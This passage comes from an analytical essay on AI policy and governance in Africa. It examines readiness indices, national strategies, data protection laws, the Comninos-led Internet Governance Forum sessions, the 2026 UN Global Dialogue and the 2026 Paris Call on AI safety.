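Their main example of progress is the Deep Learning Indaba, which brought 700 African technologists, researchers and learners to Nairobi in 2019, with 27 satellite events elsewhere on the continent. This is good evidence of interest but weaker evidence of capability, because a week-long conference is too short to train an engineer, and attendance figures don't show how many participants later found work in AI or stayed in Africa. The authors worry about health workers emigrating but do not raise the same concern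 about AI researchers, whom foreign companies can also hire.

At the 2018 session, another remote participant asked where French-speaking Africans could best study these technologies. None of the panellists who replied named a university, but one said that bringing technology to Africa was not enough, and that local people had to understand it and match it to their problems.

The chapter ends with the prediction that, with the right policy, people and capacity, AI's opportunities "will no doubt transform human development". The figures on phones and computing power give good reason to doubt this. Trained engineers will have little effect on development if they cannot afford GPUs or their intended users cannot afford data.

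### What counts as AI readiness

AI readiness is how far a country has the laws, institutions, infrastructure and skills to use AI beneficially. In their summary of Research ICT Africa's AI policy project, Comninos and his co-authors ask what readiness should mean in Africa. Sey and colleagues first measure it in the usual way and find that Africa lags behind other regions in policy and regulation. Their figures date from around 2020 and all need updating.

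They write that only Kenya and Tunisia had national AI strategies, citing an index by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. This was doubtful even then, because Mauritius had published a strategy in 2018 and Kenya had only a task force's report. Kenya did not launch a national AI strategy until March 2025. Egypt published one in 2021, and Benin, Rwanda and Senegal had strategies or policies by the end of 2023. In total, more than six African countries have adopted a national AI strategy or policy.

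Sey and colleagues also report that more than half of African countries had no privacy or data protection law. Well over half now have one. Tanzania passed its law in 2022, Nigeria in 2023, and Ethiopia and Malawi in 2024. Sey and colleagues counted 14 signatures and five ratifications for the Malabo Convention, which needed 15 ratifications to take effect. It came into force in June 2023, nine years after the African Union adopted it.

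These counts are easy to compare but can mislead. Kenya was not among the first 15 countries to ratify the convention, yet its High Court used a national data protection law to stop the roll-out of digital ID cards. A country that had ratified the convention but had no working regulator would score better while protecting people less. A national AI strategy is an even weaker sign of readiness, since a government can publish one without funding any of it.

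Sey and colleagues argue that readiness in Africa can and should have "different configurations and structures of power", and that researchers need to study it in African conditions. They do not say which measures they would add or drop. One reasonable reading is that a ranking designed around rich countries may score a government highly for buying advanced systems but miss whether people without identity documents, a smartphone or fluent English can use them.

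Who designs the index also matters. The GSMA scores 54 African countries on digital development and on how far their policies support it. By its count, ten countries now do well on both, up from three in 2024. But the GSMA represents mobile operators, who benefit from cheaper radio spectrum and lower taxes on phones, so a consumer group might define a supportive policy differently.

Even so, giving up comparable scores would be a mistake. The same GSMA index shows that only nine of the 54 countries charge neither import duty nor a special tax on phones, one fewer than in 2024. The ITU finds that 18% of African countries have reached its most advanced stage of telecommunications regulation, compared with 38% worldwide. Campaigners can use such figures to challenge a government that claims to be doing well, which would be much harder if each country defined readiness for itself. Common measures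 suit the price of data, the supply of electricity and the share of people online, because these mean much the same from one country to another. Local research is needed to establish whether a chatbot works in Bemba or whether a regulator can stop a ministry's project.

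## Who sets the rules for AI, and what African states and civil society should do

Whoever writes the norms for ethical AI decides what counts as doing well, just as the designer of a readiness index does. In the one-paragraph summary of a policy brief on AI in Africa from Research ICT Africa's AI policy project, Sey, Comninos and two colleagues argue that multinational companies, their foundations and commercial analysts drive most of the debate on AI ethics, and that they promote self-regulation out of self-interest. Multilateral organisations, researchers and activists in the Global North also work on the subject, with more concern for the public. But Sey and colleagues argue that the norms "can't be driven entirely by advanced economies" or by companies, and that researchers need to study African conditions separately.

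### Companies and self-regulation

The summary gives no example of companies promoting self-regulation, but a possible one comes from the Best Practice Forum that Comninos helped to coordinate in 2019. The forum built on eight practices from the year before, which are included in its final report, the Internet Governance Forum's *Best Practice Forum on Internet of Things, Big Data, Artificial Intelligence* (2020). One is that companies should secure their systems before selling them, with the caveat that industry self-regulation may be the best way forward because regulation could stall innovation. Another is to rely on competition, rather than the regulation of monopolies, to deal with companies that dominate data.

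Mike Nelson, who spoke for Cloudflare on the 2018 panel, was one of Comninos's co-coordinators in 2019. The report doesn't identify who wrote which practice, so it would be unfair to blame Cloudflare for these two or to treat them as Comninos's opinions. The two practices do show that an open group with company staff among its organisers can arrive at advice that companies like.

Self-regulation can be useful even when companies are self-interested, because a company knows its own software and may find a fault long before a regulator does. It becomes a problem when fixing the fault costs the company money. Net1 profited from lending to South African grant recipients, and under a voluntary code it would have faced no penalty for refusing to give up that profit.

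The claim that companies drive the debate is weaker today than around 2020. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the European Union passed a binding AI law in 2024. Governments now write more of the rules, so it matters more which governments write them.

### Common standards and small states

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published the first intergovernmental guidelines on AI in 2019. According to *AI Governance in Africa* (2024), 42 countries adopted them and none was African. The signatories included Argentina, Brazil and Peru, so not all were rich. Egypt joined in 2021, but by then it could only accept a text that other countries had already agreed on.

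A good objection to this worry is that small states may gain more from a common standard than from one they write themselves. A company is unlikely to build a separate version of its software for Malawi. If Malawi applies the same rules as fifty other countries, it can ask for the version that already complies, and its regulator can use safety tests that a larger country has paid for. The regional report on Africa in the 2019 GISWatch book, which Comninos did not write, makes the related point that differing data protection rules within Africa weaken compliance and leave companies unsure what to do.

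The natural reply is that a common standard doesn't have to be written by a few countries. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* similarly calls global governance through the UN and other multilateral bodies necessary, because AI's risks fall mainly on the Global South while the computing power is in the North. This reply is convincing in principle, but broad participation takes time and often produces vaguer rules. The Malabo Convention took nine years to come into force, even though only African states had to agree on it.

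Rules written in Africa, like those written elsewhere, can be made without giving the people they affect much say. The regional report describes the African Union's approach to data policy as largely top-down, and cites research suggesting that such processes may serve the narrow interests of governments.

Some of the work has to be done locally, whoever writes the standard. A global rule could require developers to test health chatbots for dangerous advice, but Nigerian doctors would still have to write the test questions in Hausa and decide which local remedies and drug shortages the answers should take into account. Local work of this kind is the most practical reading of Sey and colleagues' call for research in African conditions, and it is compatible with shared global rules.

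### Comninos in the Best Practice Forum

Comninos's work on rule-making was mostly organisational. The five panellists he moderated in Paris in November 2018 came from the OECD, the French university Sciences Po, Access Now, the Canadian government and Cloudflare, and none represented an African institution. At least 60 people attended, according to the session's official record, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018 BPF Artificial Intelligence, Big Data & Internet of Things* (2018).

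An audience member asked how to make decisions about technology inclusive when they seemed so centred on the West. In the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, Imane Bello of Sciences Po replied that engineers were trying to diversify training data and that others were monitoring the results. Nelson mentioned Cloudflare's efforts to hire people from many places. Better data may make a model less biased, but it gives nobody outside the company a say in whether to build it. Taylor Bentley of the Canadian government answered the question more directly. He thought governments should use their networks to bring in a range of views, which in his experience meant making many cold calls and not always getting an answer.

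The following year Comninos tried something similar by email, writing to the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), of which he was a member, according to his Research ICT Africa profile. He told subscribers it was "completely understandable" if they had never heard of the IGF or its Best Practice Forums, and offered to answer questions. The message preserved in Otieno's reply went out on the day of the meeting, so anyone who learned of the meeting from that message had only hours to prepare.

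The panel in Berlin that November was more varied. Its seven members included David Salomão of Mozambique's communications regulator and Raymond Onuoha of Research ICT Africa, as well as speakers from Brazil and China. It is unclear how much of this variety was due to Comninos, though Onuoha was his colleague.

### The remark about Paris

Comninos's best-known words on who sets the rules are easy to misread, though his record is small and none of it may be widely known. Midway through the 2018 session, a participant complained that engineers, large companies and consumer organisations were missing from the room. The participant had just come from a session on the security of connected devices, where two of the three speakers had preferred not to wait for the IGF.

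Summing up the questions, Comninos noted "many competing norm setting agendas happening in Paris". According to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, he then asked why nobody had invited the panel to the Paris Peace Forum or given it the chance to sign "the Paris agreement". He probably meant the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which President Emmanuel Macron had launched two days earlier.

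His question was about the panel, not Africa. The panel included the OECD, Canada and Cloudflare, which are not outsiders, and he complained that several bodies were writing norms in the same city in the same week without involving each other. This matters to poorer countries, although he did not make that connection, because a small ministry may have only one person to cover all the meetings, while Canada can send a different official to each.

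None of the panellists took up his question. Comninos later returned to the complaint about missing groups, pointing out that anybody could join a Best Practice Forum and suggesting that many people at the IGF did not know what was open to them. A consultant who worked with consumer organisations said they were concerned but had terrible funding shortages and moved people to more urgent work. Comninos's explanation implies that better publicity would bring in more participants. On the consultant's account, the organisations would need money for staff time, and an invitation like the one to KICTANet would achieve little by itself. For small African organisations, the shortage of money is probably the bigger obstacle, since even a free online meeting takes up an afternoon of staff time.

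### What a forum without powers can achieve

A Best Practice Forum cannot bind governments or companies, and this one's final report of 2020 carries a notice that it does not express the UN's opinion. Wim Degezelle, the consultant who supported the group, hoped that people would take its documents into policy debates elsewhere. One of the panelists, Nobuhisa Nishigata of the OECD, was working on the guidelines that 42 countries would adopt six months later, and he said he wanted to hear about good practice that the OECD could build on. An African participant with a good example could have given it directly to someone drafting the rules. There is no evidence that the session changed the OECD's text.

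A Russian official in the audience wanted the UN system to take the lead instead. Peter Micek of Access Now objected that UN General Assembly committee meetings on these subjects were closed, and that he could attend only by more or less hiding his affiliation. He thought such bodies should admit other groups on an equal footing before anyone trusted them to make policy. This is a strong objection for civil society, but states with few resources may still prefer a body where each has a vote.

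### The 2019 chapter's recommendations

Comninos, Muller and Mutung'u conclude their GISWatch chapter with several recommendations. They do not always name who should act, so the right-hand column is partly an interpretation.

| Recommendation | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Adopt a strong regulatory framework | Governments and parliaments of all nations |
| Build the capacity to enforce data protection | States, especially in the Global South |
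| Improve contact between AI researchers and politicians | Research institutions and the political bodies that can fund the use of AI |
| Work within a human rights framework | Researchers, engineers and politicians |
| Include the people most affected from the beginning | Anyone introducing the technology, including governments, donors and companies |

These are recommendations more than demands on the Global North. Comninos and his co-authors do not ask rich countries to pay for anything, share computer chips or open up their models. They point to two efforts already under way to include affected people: the AI4D network, set up in Nairobi in 2019, and UNESCO's forum on AI in Africa.

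Of the recommendations, enforcement most needs money, but they do not specify who would provide it. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025), which scores African countries on how far they have acted on their ambitions for AI, argues that progress depends on governments carrying out more of their plans. A data protection law can also be weaker in practice than on paper, because a regulator that cannot inspect a lender's model has to rely on the lender's description of it.

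Including people from the beginning is cheaper than including them later, but its value depends on what they can still change. If Kenya had consulted Nubian communities before designing its digital ID, they could have argued for accepting other proof of identity. Once the government has signed the contracts, officials who consult them can do little more than explain the decision.

### When the government is the problem

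Giving African states more say over AI does not necessarily give their citizens more say. A government may want to use face recognition to track its opponents, and could defend this as a sovereign choice suited to local conditions. Adams lists both face recognition and foreign influence among six main concerns about AI in Africa, and the two can occur together, as in Zimbabwe's agreement with CloudWalk. A campaigner in Harare may get more help from an international rule that Zimbabwe's government did not write than from a national law.

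This is a serious objection to any argument that treats "Africa" as a single interest, and Sey and colleagues' summary is too short to answer it. The 2019 chapter deals with it better, because it calls for all parties to work under a human rights framework and discusses state surveillance as well as the power of companies. But a strong regulatory framework protects people from their own government only if it also binds the police and ministries, and if judges are willing to enforce it, as the Kenyan High Court was. Where courts are weaker, it may be safer not to collect the data at all.

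### New laws or old ones

Another objection is that African states may not need new AI laws. If a bank's software rejects loan applicants because of their ethnicity, an existing law against discrimination in lending can apply whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. A new law also takes officials' time and needs a regulator. A policy expert interviewed for the GISWatch regional report doubted that a government still struggling to set up school meals would put data policy for AI first.

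The regional report favours data protection rules that apply to any technology, and calls for civil society to help adapt existing regulations. In its 2018 practices, the Best Practice Forum also advised regulating what an application does rather than how it does it. Comninos and his co-authors call for a strong framework but do not specify a separate AI act, so a country could follow their recommendation by amending its data protection, consumer and equality laws.

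Existing laws do leave gaps, particularly with foreign companies. The regional report recommends that firms handling Africans' data be required to follow local privacy law whether or not they have registered a local business. It overstates the problem by claiming that Facebook, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had not registered in any African country, since Google and Microsoft had South African subsidiaries. The proposal is still sensible for countries where such firms have customers but no office. It would make sense to try existing law first and then legislate for the cases it does not cover.

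### African initiatives since 2024

The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) comes close to what Sey and colleagues wanted. It prioritises developing and adapting AI for African conditions, and covers benefits, capabilities, risks, investment and cooperation. Its principles include human rights and inclusion, as the 2019 chapter's did. But it is not a treaty, and member states face no penalty for ignoring it.

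African researchers have also proposed norms of their own. Segun and colleagues call for an African AI safety institute and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety. Most of the institutions behind their paper are African, including universities and research bodies in South Africa and Ghana, and the others are in Canada and Britain. Comninos and his co-authors wanted affected people to join the discussion, while Segun and colleagues propose permanent African bodies, which would need ongoing funding.

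### The UN Global Dialogue

African states were entitled to take part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and calls the meeting the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said AI was too consequential for a few to shape. Whitehead's *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance* (2026) reports that Morocco's ambassador made a similar appeal before the meeting.

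Civil society also took part. In *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, the Forum and the Global South Alliance called for an AI paradigm led by the Global South, a bolder demand than anything in the 2019 chapter. APC (2026) gave a keynote address. Comninos's membership of APC is not enough to attribute the joint statement or the address to him.

Comninos and his co-authors wanted both a human rights framework and a larger role for the Global South, but the Dialogue also exposed a tension between these goals. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that includes nearly all African states, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan also left human rights out, while Uruguay included them, so the split was not simply between North and South. The recurring theme was access to AI, on which the Dialogue could produce commitments,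 according to the blog. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

### The Paris Call of 2026

On the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026, Macron hosted another Paris declaration, this time on advanced AI. The signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promised to work on common safety tests, share warnings of serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers also promised ways to shut down their models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that about 50 people joined the discussions by video, and that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

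The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and four civil society groups as the first signatories, none of them African. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. It is unclear whether Sierra Leone, the only African state on the list, influenced the wording. In the Office of the President of Sierra Leone's *Sierra Leone's President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*, Bio also demanded a greater African voice in global governance.

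Sierra Leone could benefit from the part of the declaration in which policymakers recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. A country that uses foreign models would need that clarity. But the declaration is mainly about dangerous misuse and loss of control, and it does not mention data protection, discrimination or human rights. It credits earlier work by the G7, the Seoul AI summit and the UN Security Council, but not the Global Dialogue that nearly 170 states had attended four months earlier.
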